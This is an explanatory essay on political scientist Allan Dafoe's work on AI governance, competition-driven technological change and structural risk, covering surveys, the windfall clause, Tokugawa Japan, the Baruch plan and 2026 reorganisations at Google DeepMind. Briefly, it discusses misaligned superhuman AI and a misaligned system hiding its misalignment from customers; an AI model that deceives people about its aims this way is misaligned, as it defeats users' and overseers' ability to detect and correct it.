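# Allan Dafoe on AI governance, structural risk and cooperative AI

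## Dafoe's career and what he means by AI governance

Allan Dafoe is a political scientist who studies how societies can manage the arrival of powerful artificial intelligence. While at the University of Oxford he founded GovAI, short for the Centre for the Governance of AI. Since 2021 he has worked at Google DeepMind, which builds Google's Gemini models. He helped to establish the field of AI governance, the study of the norms, institutions and policies that shape how people build and use AI, and of how to make them good. He has also argued that competition between groups drives much of technological change, that some serious risks from AI come from the incentives people face, and that researchers should build AI that is good at cooperating. He did much of this work with coauthors.

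### From great-power peace to Google DeepMind

Dafoe studied war before he turned to AI. Before 2016 he was a professor at Yale, where, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Allan Dafoe*, he worked on the causes of the liberal peace (the tendency of liberal states not to fight one another) and on reputation and honour as motives for war. He also developed statistical tools for causal inference. Some of the papers listed in GovAI's profile, *Allan Dafoe*, are closely related to his later work on AI. One paper on coercion deals with a neglected condition for a threat to work, which is that the target must believe it will be spared if it gives in, as well as punished if it resists. Rivals in a race to build AI also struggle to believe one another's promises.

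At Oxford, Dafoe built up GovAI inside the Future of Humanity Institute, which studied large-scale risks under its director, the philosopher Nick Bostrom. GovAI is now an independent non-profit, and Dafoe remains on its board. He is also a founder and trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports research on cooperation among machines and people. Oxford, GovAI and Dafoe's own biography, dated July 2024, all list his title at Google DeepMind as Director of Frontier Safety and Governance.

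In a 2025 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Dafoe described his team at Google DeepMind as "quite small", with three areas of work. Frontier safety covers testing for dangerous capabilities, forecasting when they will arrive, and planning how to manage the risk. Frontier governance involves advising on norms, regulations and institutions. Frontier planning covers what might come up further ahead, on the way to AGI.

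The term "frontier" recurs in Dafoe's work. He told the interviewer that it is a new word, almost a term of art, for large general-purpose models like Gemini. A frontier model is one at or near the limit of current capability. The paper *Frontier AI Regulation* helped the word spread in policy circles in 2023. Several people from GovAI co-wrote the paper, but Dafoe did not.

Alignment means getting an AI system to act as the people it works for intend. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that outperforms skilled humans at most tasks, and Dafoe has helped to define the term more precisely. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Noah Fiedel and colleagues, including Dafoe and the DeepMind cofounder Shane Legg, proposes levels of performance. An "emerging" system does about as well as an unskilled person or slightly better. A "competent" one matches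 at least the median skilled adult, an "expert" one the 90th percentile and a "virtuoso" one the 99th, while a "superhuman" system beats everybody. To count as general, a system has to reach the level across a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The paper places the chatbots of 2023 at the "emerging" level. On this view, a forecast of when AGI will arrive means little unless it specifies a level. The paper rates autonomy separately, because the same model poses different risks as a tool that a person consults and as an agent that acts alone.

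### The 2018 research agenda

Dafoe gave an early outline of the field in *AI Governance* (2018), a research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute. He wrote most of the text, with contributions from many colleagues. He distinguishes AI safety, which deals with the technical question of how to build AI, from AI governance, which deals with the institutions and contexts in which people build and use it. The purpose of governance is to raise the odds that those people have the "goals, incentives, worldview, time, training, resources, support, and organizational home" to do so for the benefit of humanity. Time is an important item on this list, since a laboratory may know how to make a system safer and still skip the step because a rival is three months behind.

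Dafoe motivates the field by asking the reader to imagine a leading laboratory that sees a breakthrough coming. With a big push, it could have superhuman capabilities within 6 to 24 months in areas such as cyber-operations, persuasion or AI research. Nobody knows which capability will come first or how hard it will be to build safely. The governance problem is to be ready for that moment. In 2018 this was a thought experiment that Dafoe called urgent and "not implausible", but it now seems less hypothetical. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes frontier companies as racing to build systems that improve themselves, and thinks people may share the world with agents smarter than any human within a couple of years.

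Dafoe names four sources of catastrophic risk:

- Robust totalitarianism. Lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and sensors everywhere could move power from the public to elites, and above all to leaders.
- War between great powers, possibly nuclear. AI could give whoever strikes first an extreme advantage, or shift power so fast that a state is tempted to attack before it falls behind. It could also speed up a crisis beyond what people can manage.
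- Superhuman systems whose aims do not fully match human values, which could end in human extinction or some other permanent loss. Racing makes this worse, since safety work takes time and money.
- Erosion of values through competition. Each actor repeatedly has to choose between what it cares about and what will keep it in the game.

Only one of the four involves a machine out of control. Dafoe sees all four as externalities, harms that fall on people other than those who cause them, in this case across borders and generations. He then makes the strong claim that building the right institutions is "plausibly close to a necessary and sufficient condition" for dealing with the risks. The claim that institutions are necessary is persuasive for totalitarianism and war, which are political problems to begin with. It is harder to accept that they are sufficient for dealing with misaligned AI,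 because good institutions can give researchers time and make them use the methods they have, but cannot guarantee that a method exists.

The agenda divides research into three clusters. The *technical landscape* covers what AI could do, how to measure and forecast its progress, and what safety requires. *AI politics* covers the conduct of firms, governments, publics and researchers, including domestic issues such as inequality and surveillance and international ones such as arms races. *Ideal governance* covers the arrangements people would choose if they could cooperate, including the values, institutions and positive visions of the future involved. Dafoe has since coauthored work in all three.

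### Forecasts, public opinion and a plan for the profits

Forecasting is part of the technical landscape. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018), Katja Grace, John Salvatier, Dafoe and colleagues wrote to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The survey asked when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In aggregate, the respondents gave a 10% chance of this within nine years and a 50% chance within 45. When the question was instead about machines able to take over every *occupation*, the 50% estimate was 122 years. The two questions describe nearly the same event, so the 77-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view. In the agenda, Dafoe warned that the respondents were not expert forecasters and that nobody knew how well calibrated they were.

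Dafoe worked on a second survey, which Baobao Zhang led in late 2019, and used its results in his chapter for *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*. His *AI Governance* reports that machine learning researchers gave a median 8% chance of broadly human-level AI within one decade, 22% within two, and better than even odds by 2060. This was close to the earlier survey's result.

In late 2023, Grace and a new team that did not include Dafoe surveyed 2,778 researchers and found a 50% date of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the same question had produced a year before. The 50% date for the question about occupations was still much later, at 2116. Even this survey is three years old and predates the agents of 2026. The results are more useful as a record of how quickly expert opinion can shift than as a guide to when anything will happen.

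*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), an example of research on AI politics, reported a YouGov survey of 2,000 American adults from June 2018. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI and 22% opposed it, while 82% agreed that AI and robots should be managed carefully. The median respondent saw a 54% chance that machines would outperform humans at almost all economically relevant tasks within ten years, a much higher estimate than experts gave. Asked about the effects of such machines, 34% expected harm and 26% expected benefit, and 12% chose the worst option, which mentioned possible human extinction.

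The 82% figure is the one people cite, but it is the least informative of these because "careful management" is easy to endorse and commits a respondent to no particular law. The support does seem stable. GovAI's later preliminary results, from more than 13,000 people in 11 countries, again showed overwhelming majorities in favour in Europe and the United States. A government that wants to act on AI can therefore expect goodwill at the start. These surveys did not test whether that goodwill would survive a specific and expensive rule.

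The third cluster is the least developed, perhaps because it requires researchers to make proposals. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe, Peter Cihon, Ben Garfinkel and colleagues, including Dafoe, proposed that AI companies sign a binding promise, well in advance, to give away a share of their profits if those profits ever became enormous relative to the output of the world economy. In their illustrative schedule, a firm would give away nothing from profits below 0.1% of gross world product, 1% of the portion between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the portion between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

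The timing is clever because such profits are now improbable for any given company, so the promise has a low expected cost and earns goodwill with employees and the public. Once a company has the money, it has a strong reason to refuse. It would also have a strong reason to break an earlier promise, and enforcement would be least certain at that point, because a firm that earns a tenth of the world's output may be more powerful than the courts that would have to hold it to its word.

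### A wider definition

In the Handbook chapter, Dafoe gives "AI governance" two meanings. Descriptively, it refers to the policies, norms, laws and institutions that shape how people build and deploy AI. Normatively, it refers to the aspiration that these promote good decisions, which he defines as effective, safe, inclusive, legitimate and adaptive. He adds that governance includes much more than what governments do. He presents the older description, about how humanity can best navigate the transition to advanced AI, as "one formulation" among others.

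The 2018 formula defines the field by a destination, so a scholar of present-day hiring algorithms might reasonably think it excluded their work. The later definition includes that work. Dafoe broadened his four risks in the same way. He grouped totalitarianism with inequality and social turbulence, a cluster whose mechanisms include a falling share of income for labour and more polarised public debate. He also placed misaligned AI beside the old political problem of controlling corporations, armies and parties. Existing solutions to that problem are patchwork and sometimes fail catastrophically, as military coups show, and he expects the two control problems to become entangled as AI makes some of these organisations more powerful.

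AI governance may be too broad to treat as a single category, since an expert on nuclear arms control has little to offer on the labour share of income. Dafoe answers that lessons transfer between the parts and that the policy opportunities overlap. He wants the field to favour what he calls scalable governance, which is work on today's problems that will also help with extreme ones later. His argument is convincing for some pairs of problems and weak for others. Rules for auditing models, for example, could both improve fairness and reduce catastrophic risk. As the field grows, it will presumably split into specialities, and the broad label will matter less.

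### What he has said about extinction

Dafoe opens the 2018 agenda by explaining that his focus on extreme risks does not necessarily mean he thinks such disasters are likely, or that they matter more than lesser ones. He focuses on them because they often need earlier attention, markets are less likely to deal with them, and he was writing for readers who already gave priority to extreme stakes. The opening caveat is easy to overlook because he also says in the abstract that the consequences of AI could plausibly "dwarf other global concerns". The two statements are compatible because even a modest chance of losing everything can justify a great deal of work.

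In 2020 Dafoe quoted the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century, but gave no figure of his own. In May 2023 he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Because the statement is about priority and gives no probability, it fits the position he had held since 2018, and his signature is not evidence that he thinks extinction is probable.

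### How research is supposed to help

In a 2020 essay, Dafoe considered what AI governance researchers should produce if their field exists to prepare for a moment that nobody can describe in advance. His model has two stages. Research first produces assets, which later help people such as chief executives, generals, diplomats and AI researchers make important decisions well. These assets include written answers to questions, trained experts, the experts' credibility and contacts, and a shared sense of where the dangers lie.

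Dafoe estimated that about 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from growing a competent and connected field. Many funders instead think of research as a product, expecting to pay for an answer and get one, as with a vaccine. For technical AI safety, he thought the written product accounted for more of the value, though still under half. He predicted that any detailed blueprint for the international control of AI drafted years ahead would almost certainly fail, but that the people who had tried to draft it would be better prepared than those who had not.

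His example is the attempt to bring nuclear weapons under international control in 1946. H. G. Wells had imagined atomic bombs as early as 1913, which helped a few scientists see the need for global control. But the outcome in 1946 depended on details no one could have planned for, such as espionage, quarrels over Eastern Europe and the habits of particular officials. The most serious American plan, the Acheson–Lilienthal Report, would not have existed without scientists such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, almost stopped it, and Bernard Baruch, who presented a version to the United Nations, distorted it and argued for it badly. Dafoe concluded that a field needs experts who have adaptable knowledge and the trust of whoever holds power at the time.

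The 80% figure is a guess, and a convenient one for someone who runs a research centre, since it is hard to show that a field-building programme has failed. The careers of GovAI's alumni give it some support. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Dafoe pointed to Jade Leung, who worked closely with him at GovAI, later led a governance team at OpenAI and then became chief technology officer of the British government's AI safety institute. Several other alumni took prominent posts. These careers show that the field placed people near decisions, but not that the decisions improved as a result, which is the second stage of his model and much harder to check.

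### Whether to work inside an AI company

Dafoe followed his own advice about access when he joined DeepMind. Before 2021 he had been an informal adviser to Demis Hassabis, then the company's chief executive, and to Legg. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined because an insider understands the choices a company faces and can reach many more of the people who make them. He argued from history that in a crisis a lot depends on who is in the room, the ideas they bring and their character.

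The second half of his argument is that an adviser should strengthen leaders who grasp the full stakes and care about safety, are competent enough to carry out what they intend ("clumsy hands" can ruin good intentions), and have the wisdom to decide under deep uncertainty. Dafoe judged Hassabis and Legg "extremely impressive" on these counts. His praise indicates that his case for working there depends on their having these qualities, but it is weak evidence that they do, because they were his employers.

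In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged the opposite course. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, grants Dafoe's main premise that people inside have far more information and resources with which to do good. But he objects that their efforts are not slowing a dangerous race enough, and sometimes conflict with the company's main goal of shipping the next model. He also does not trust in the character of leaders. He names Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as men who have often spoken about the risk but done too little about it, under pressure from shareholders, profits and one another. Bengio has an interest here too, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safe AI, and his letter is partly an appeal for recruits.

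Bengio also cites 1946, but in his version the plan for atomic control was "undone by a race that neither side would step out of first". Dafoe's version includes the race too, but he dwells on Oppenheimer, Groves and Baruch. Much of their disagreement is about whether individuals had real room to change the outcome. If they did, briefing them is worth a career, but if the race had already settled it, a better adviser would only have changed the wording of a plan that was going to fail anyway. Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for the independent evaluator METR, is closer to Bengio in thinking that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety.

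Neither side has much direct evidence. Dafoe gives his advice in private, so outsiders can hardly tell whether he has changed a decision at Google. Bengio does not show that departures would slow the companies, which might hire less cautious replacements. His argument is strongest for ordinary safety researchers, whose work makes a product easier to release and who never meet the chief executive. It is weaker for someone in Dafoe's position, as long as the executives he advises keep their authority and the company keeps its safety staff closely involved in the work.

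Google changed both of those things in the summer of 2026. At the end of August, the trade press, including DIGITIMES in *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026), reported that the company was moving a responsibility team of roughly 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs, the division that handles lobbying and public policy. The team tests Google's models for risks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026), an article on a Russian technology site that draws on reporting by Quartz. Several members feared for their independence and their access to the people who build the models. Helen King, the vice-president who leads the team, replied that its direction, headcount, computing resources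 and access to DeepMind would stay the same, and that it would keep publishing. Google said it wanted to bring its safety and responsibility teams together to give them more influence.

These reports concern the responsibility team, which is separate from Dafoe's group. In 2025 he had described the responsibility teams as partners of his group. The episode still bears on his argument because it shows how little control safety staff have over which division they report to. King's assurances may hold, but a team that assesses dangerous capabilities now reports to the division whose job is to present Google favourably to governments, and its members did not choose that.

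DeepMind's change of leadership bears more directly on the argument from character. Earlier in August, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026), Hassabis gave up the daily running of Google DeepMind to become its chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, a longtime DeepMind researcher who had moved to California, took over research and operations, while Hassabis stayed in London to work on vision and strategy. Hassabis may well keep a lot of influence, and Kavukcuoglu may have every quality on Dafoe's list. But if the case for working at a company rests on who leads it, that case has to be made again when the leader changes. Google made this change under pressure, as it was months late with its most powerful model and was losing researchers to its rivals.

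## Why Dafoe thinks competition drives technology

Dafoe thinks people choose which technologies to build and use, but competition between groups limits which of those choices can last. He developed this idea as an academic, long before he joined Google, in an argument with sociologists and historians who mostly considered the question settled. Google's reorganisation in 2026, made under pressure from its rivals, fits the idea.

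### The quarrel over technological determinism

Technological determinism is a family of claims that technology develops partly by its own logic and shapes society more than people choose. Some writers from the 1960s to the 1980s made sweeping versions of these claims. Lewis Mumford wrote of "the Machine", which people serve as cogs. Jacques Ellul wrote of *la technique*, a demand for efficiency that still lets people make choices, but only under pressure. Langdon Winner described technology as autonomous.

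A later generation objected that anyone who studies an invention closely finds engineers, customers and officials making choices, never technology acting on its own. Their view, social constructivism, is that these people's choices, ideas and interests decide what form technology takes. The early bicycle, for example, had many competing designs, and nothing guaranteed that the modern one would win.

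Dafoe began his doctorate at Cornell, in a department known for this approach. He wanted to explain long-run trends, but his teachers told him that determinism was a straw man no serious scholar defended. Dafoe's *On Technological Determinism* (2015) argues that the phrase had become mainly a critic's term, useful for dismissing a claim without testing it. He based this on a review of 60 references, the 20 that Google Scholar ranked highest for the phrase in each of three leading journals on technology and society. The review supports his complaint with systematic evidence, but constructivists were strong in that field, so it reveals little about how economists or historians of whole civilisations use the idea.

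The old determinists may also have been less extreme than their reputation. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, points out that Ellul and Winner thought technology ran by itself largely because societies neglected to scrutinize it politically. On that reading, they were describing a political failure that people could in principle correct.

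Dafoe's remedy was to split determinism into separate claims, which a reader can accept or reject one at a time. He went through several of them on 80,000 Hours:

- *Technological politics* is the claim that people build their political aims into designs. The straight boulevards of Paris helped cavalry reach a riot.
- *Technological momentum* is the inertia that a large system gains from the money already sunk in it. American cities spread out to suit the car, and it is now hard to give them dense centres for pedestrians.
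- *Unintended consequences* can carry a society somewhere that nobody chose. Farming is a plausible example, since the typical person's health probably declined for a long time after people adopted it.
- *Long-run trends* seem to persist whatever individuals intend. Transport has become faster over the centuries, and the number of transistors on a chip has risen so steadily that engineers could predict it years ahead.

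Constructivists can easily accept the point about boulevards. The long-run trends are harder for them to explain, because a detailed history of one invention cannot show why so many histories follow the same trend. In Dafoe's example from AI, researchers knew how to train neural networks by gradient descent, a method of many small corrections, long before it had much impact. Computing was too expensive, so the breakthrough could hardly have come much earlier. Once computing was cheap, any doctoral student could experiment with the method, so the breakthrough was unlikely to come much later.

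### What the scale of a study hides

Dafoe noticed that scholars' conclusions tended to follow their methods. Those who study particular decisions usually find human choice, while those who study centuries usually find constraint. He proposed that both can be right within their own scope, which depends mainly on the scale of the analysis.

Dafoe explains this with an imaginary science of waves. One group of scientists studies wind and another studies thrown rocks, and both can show exactly how their cause moves water. A third scientist has noticed that the sea is highest when the Moon is overhead, but can't explain why. The others would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, although they could fairly ask for a mechanism.

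The analogy assumes that history has a real large-scale pattern, which is easier to dispute than the existence of tides. Still, it shows that Dafoe had to explain to his critics how ordinary decisions could produce a trend that nobody controls.

### The mechanism, step by step

His answer is military–economic adaptationism. The argument runs as follows:

1. Any way of living, meaning a society's technology together with its customs and institutions, needs resources to survive and spread.
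2. Groups compete for those resources through trade and, for most of history, through war.
3. Some technologies change who wins.
4. A group that refuses such a technology must eventually adopt it or lose resources to the groups that did.

A well-known argument against determinism was that technology merely opens a door and doesn't force anyone to do anything. Dafoe replied that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". One group's decision to use a technology is enough to put pressure on the rest, even if nobody likes it.

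The theory leaves a lot of room for choice, because many technologies make no difference to who wins. In his thesis, Dafoe arranged the pressures in layers. Individual psychology and local decisions are at the bottom, then culture, then military and economic competition. The environment is at the top, since a society can beat all its rivals and still exhaust the land it lives on. A new kind of art, for example, can flourish locally for any reason, but it can spread everywhere only if somebody pays for it.

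Wars are rare, so the theory also has to explain how they shape ordinary decisions. Dafoe's explanation is "vicarious selection," a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Aircraft designers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one plane after another to see which ones crash. Governments and firms likewise imagine defeat or bankruptcy and adapt before it happens. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If a government buys weapons against a rival that never attacks, one historian can attribute the purchase to competition and another to an ideology of military greatness. Dafoe concedes that this is a real problem of method.

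### Japan, guns and Commodore Perry

Dafoe tested the idea by looking for a society that had gone against what competition rewards. He chose Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from the early 1600s until the 1860s. In his telling, Japan had guns and cannon at the start of the period. The shogunate then brought the gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until the country lost the technology. Samurai kept their place at the top of a feudal society, and Japan had little contact with the outside world.

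In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan to open it to trade. His steamships moved upwind without sails. He demonstrated his cannon, gave the Japanese white flags so that they could ask him to stop a bombardment, and said he would return in a year with more ships. About fifteen years of upheaval ended in the Meiji Restoration of 1868, and the new government sent people abroad to learn Western industry. Within several decades Japan was strong enough to fight the United States and Britain for control of Asia. In Dafoe's view, Japan had been able to keep to its own choice only until the West decided to force a different one on it.

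Dafoe's account of guns in Japan closely resembles one that Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made famous in a 1979 book. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that Japanese historians have dismissed Perrin's claim as having no basis in the archives. Peasants kept guns for hunting and for driving animals off their crops. A survey of major parts of the Kumamoto domain counted 1,630 guns among peasants in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, peasants had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. After a serious uprising in 1637–38, one new lord returned the weapons his predecessor had confiscated from villagers.

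The rules that did exist dealt mostly with who could carry swords, which marked a person's class. According to Enomoto, private violence was low because the state punished it severely, villages vetted gun owners, and lords and peasants had an informal understanding that neither would shoot at the other.

This removes the most striking part of Dafoe's case, that Japan renounced a decisive weapon for two centuries. His broader claim that military competition drives technology holds up better. Japan's rulers faced little military competition at home or abroad, and their guns barely improved. When foreign rivals appeared with much better weapons, Japan changed course quickly. More old matchlocks would not have stopped Perry anyway, because Japan had missed the Industrial Revolution.

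Geography helped determine when outside pressure reached Japan. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, observed that the sea allowed Japan to fall far behind before anyone could threaten it, and that a country on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to do so. Dafoe accepts that few cases are this clear, because most societies fear or imitate their neighbours long before a fleet arrives.

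### Long peace and deliberate restraint

Wiblin also asked whether the theory still applies to a country like Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and surely doesn't base its housing policy on fear of a French invasion. Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era and that this can weaken the pressure. He added that warnings about falling behind an adversary can still influence domestic politics in almost any country.

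His other reply, which draws on the historian Thomas Hughes, was about electricity. He told 80,000 Hours that Britain long preferred small local power systems, which suited its taste for local democracy, but gave them up for a national grid when the costs became excessive around the Second World War. The dates fit less neatly than he suggests, because Parliament set up the body that built the grid in 1926, when the country was at peace. The example is better evidence for economic pressure, which continues during a long peace, than for military pressure.

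Governments have also rejected some technologies altogether. President Nixon ended America's offensive biological weapons programme in 1969, and a treaty banning such weapons opened for signature in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly ran a huge programme. On a crude reading of Dafoe's fourth step, the United States should have had to copy the Soviets or decline. It did neither, probably because biological weapons are slow, hard to aim, and add little for a country that already has nuclear weapons. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, many countries then banned the cloning of people, and there is still no verified human clone. This case is easier to explain, because a state that allowed human cloning would gain no obvious advantage over its rivals.

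Dafoe can say that competition never favoured either technology. That is probably true, but the answer is dangerous, because if we judge which technologies are useful by which ones spread, his theory can never be proved wrong. A fairer test would use a technology that rivals recognised as decisive from the beginning.

### The failure to control the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb meets that condition. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) studied the attempts between 1944 and 1951 to place the bomb under international control. The physicist Niels Bohr told Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 that he feared an arms race, before anyone had tested a bomb. In December 1945 Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. Bernard Baruch presented the American plan to the commission in June 1946, and the Soviet Union responded with its own plan a few days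 later. The talks had failed by the end of the year.

According to *you need to know about the baruch plan*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, the plan would have required the Soviet Union to accept intrusive inspections in return for a promise that the United States would eventually give up its own weapons. The Soviet Union instead tested a bomb in 1949.

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure was "overdetermined", meaning it had more causes than it needed. The two powers mistrusted each other, had conflicting interests around the world and expected very different things from a deal. This conclusion fits poorly with Dafoe's 2020 essay, which emphasized how much the individuals involved had mattered, and it brings him closer to Bengio's view that the race itself undid the plan. But Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that this is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed the result.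 They therefore draw their lessons mainly from how people behaved along the way.

Some of that behaviour is surprising if competition leaves no room for choice. Influential people in the only country with the bomb seriously considered giving up its monopoly. In a passage reprinted in BlueDot Impact's *Historical case studies of technology governance and international agreements*, the study names a spectacularly disruptive technology and a sense of crisis in international politics as two conditions that help such radical ideas become official policy. Support from hard-headed believers in national power may also be crucial, although in 1946 it was often tenuous or cynical.

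AI looks harder to control than nuclear weapons in several respects. Private companies build it, it already has great economic value, and outsiders cannot detect its development as easily as a nuclear test. Extra warheads add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having. This last difference matters most for Dafoe's theory, because a rival can safely stop competing once it has enough of a technology.

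### Does talk of inevitability help to make it true?

Many critics think the theory does harm even if parts of it are correct. If people hear that AGI is coming whatever they do, they may stop asking whether they want it. Dotson calls determinism a "governing mentality", a set of half-examined assumptions that makes some choices unthinkable. His example is "agribusiness", a term American officials and companies used in the mid-twentieth century to present centralised industrial farming as the next stage of progress. Farm policy came to favour large corporations, and the outcome then looked natural. Citizens who believe they can't control technology leave it to experts and firms, and so lose control of it.

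Dafoe replies that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort, because a system under competitive pressure can resist as hard as they push. He would rather they work where a change will last.

This is good advice, but it does not fully answer Dotson's objection, because beliefs are part of Dafoe's own mechanism. A company may race because it expects its rivals to, and public talk of inevitability strengthens that expectation. The warning is most useful when it comes with an account of what would let everyone stop, which is partly why Dafoe later turned to cooperation. Without that account, companies that want to keep racing can use the warning to justify doing so.

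A lawsuit filed in November 2026 directly challenges this way of thinking. Four non-profits asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). In their complaint, they object that no other industry may treat its development of unsafe products as "inevitable". They also want to bar AI systems from directing research into more capable ones, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The case rests on California's Unfair Competition Law. A day after the filing, no defendant had responded in court and no judge had ruled, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

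The suit is well designed for the problem Dafoe describes, since an order would bind five rivals at once and none would fall behind another by obeying. It would not bind developers in China, and President Trump already defends rapid development as a way to stay ahead of them. Dafoe's theory predicts that this argument would make any freeze increasingly hard to maintain. A freeze that held for years while foreign developers caught up would be strong evidence against him. A dismissal would be much weaker evidence about his theory, because a judge could find that a state consumer law does not extend this far.

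### What can still be steered

Dafoe does think people can influence the order in which technologies arrive. Differential technological development means trying to make protective technologies arrive before the dangerous ones they guard against. His favourite example is the seatbelt, which could in principle have been invented before the car, so that it was ready when cars spread. A vaccine developed before an outbreak would work the same way. People can also promote a substitute, such as solar power cheap enough to displace fossil fuels.

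The seatbelt example also shows, though Dafoe does not draw this out, that a safety technology may need a rule requiring people to use it, which inventing the technology earlier would not supply. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, but New York, the first American state to make people wear one, passed its law only 25 years later, in 1984.

Dafoe calls the idea very important but gives reasons to doubt that it is practical. Someone has to spot two viable paths at a moment when a little extra effort would decide which one is taken. Knowing even one viable next step is valuable enough to build a business on, so others are probably pursuing it already. They must also predict where each path leads, including the later technologies it will lead to, and people have a poor record of foreseeing even direct effects. Dafoe advises particular care before a large investment in new infrastructure,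 because sunk costs make it harder to turn back. But he thinks many stories about technology getting locked into the wrong path are exaggerated, and that the path taken was usually the more viable one.

A further problem with safety research is that the market would have paid for some of it anyway, because an AI assistant that ignores its instructions is a bad product. Researchers worried about AGI helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. This became a standard way to make assistants useful. Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that without any investment motivated by safety, such progress might have come two years later, though that figure is a guess. He still considers alignment research a very good bet, and two years would be a valuable head start if dangerous systems are only a few years away.

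Dafoe concludes that safety researchers should look for work that market incentives will not produce in time. His example is deception, where a misaligned system hides its misalignment. Customers complain when an assistant misunderstands them, which gives its maker a commercial reason to fix the fault, but they will not complain about an aim the system has hidden from them.

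## Structural risk: harm that comes from incentives and competition

A laboratory may skip a safety step because a rival is close behind, even if nobody is malicious and the engineers fully understand the resulting fault. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) argued in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that the usual ways of classifying AI's dangers leave out such cases.

### Misuse, accident and structure

Most people who wrote about the dangers of AI at the time divided them into misuse and accident risks. Misuse risk is harm from someone using AI unethically, most clearly when the motive is malicious, as when a fraudster fakes a voice. Accident risk is harm from an AI system behaving in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories draw attention to the last step before the harm. Policymakers then focus on that step too, through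 ethics guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous tools and punishment for culprits.

They proposed looking further back, at structural risk, which arises from the incentives and environment in which people act. AI shapes these conditions and is shaped by them. Their test is to pick one agent, such as a criminal or a careless engineer, and imagine that this person had behaved better. If the risk would have stayed much the same because others faced the same pressures, the cause is structural. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

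Dafoe told 80,000 Hours that structure is "upstream" of accidents and misuse because it makes them more or less likely. He does not treat structural risk as a separate third category, so a crash can be an accident and also have a structural cause.

### The railways of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis

According to one prominent account of the First World War, Europe's armies depended on interlocking train timetables, so a government had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. Whoever mobilised first gained an advantage, and stopping halfway was very hard. The trains worked as their builders intended and nobody misused them, so more careful engineering would not have changed the outcome.

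It is harder to rule out that a different ruler or general would have made a difference. On 1 August 1914 the Kaiser asked his chief of staff, Helmuth von Moltke, to send the army east against Russia instead of west. Moltke answered that nobody could improvise such a deployment, though the general who ran the military railways later insisted that he could have done it. Both the timetable and commanders' beliefs about it limited their choices. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered.

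Dafoe's other example is the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The American and Soviet leaders were legitimate and acted for their countries, and their weapons had no relevant flaw, yet the leaders risked nuclear war. Dafoe attributes this to a geopolitical structure that led them into brinkmanship.

The test is less conclusive here than he implies. Kennedy chose a naval blockade when several advisers wanted air strikes, and another president might have chosen the strikes. Dafoe also thinks individual character matters a great deal in a crisis, which is why he went to advise executives at DeepMind. The two views are compatible if structure determines how often such crises arise and how dangerous they are at the start, while individuals affect how each one ends. In that case, the test works for a whole class of events but is of little use for any single one.

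### How AI could change the structure

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. AI could help a state track its rival's submarines and mobile missiles by analyzing far more sensor data. A country that fears losing its weapons has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it only wants to defend itself. The resulting war might involve no AI weapons. Zwetsloot and Dafoe offered this as an illustration and left open how plausible it was.

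Their economic examples are similar. If AI gives big companies larger advantages of scale, markets may move towards monopoly. If it makes personal data cheaper to collect and more profitable, privacy may erode. These harms could occur even if every firm obeyed the law and its software worked as intended.

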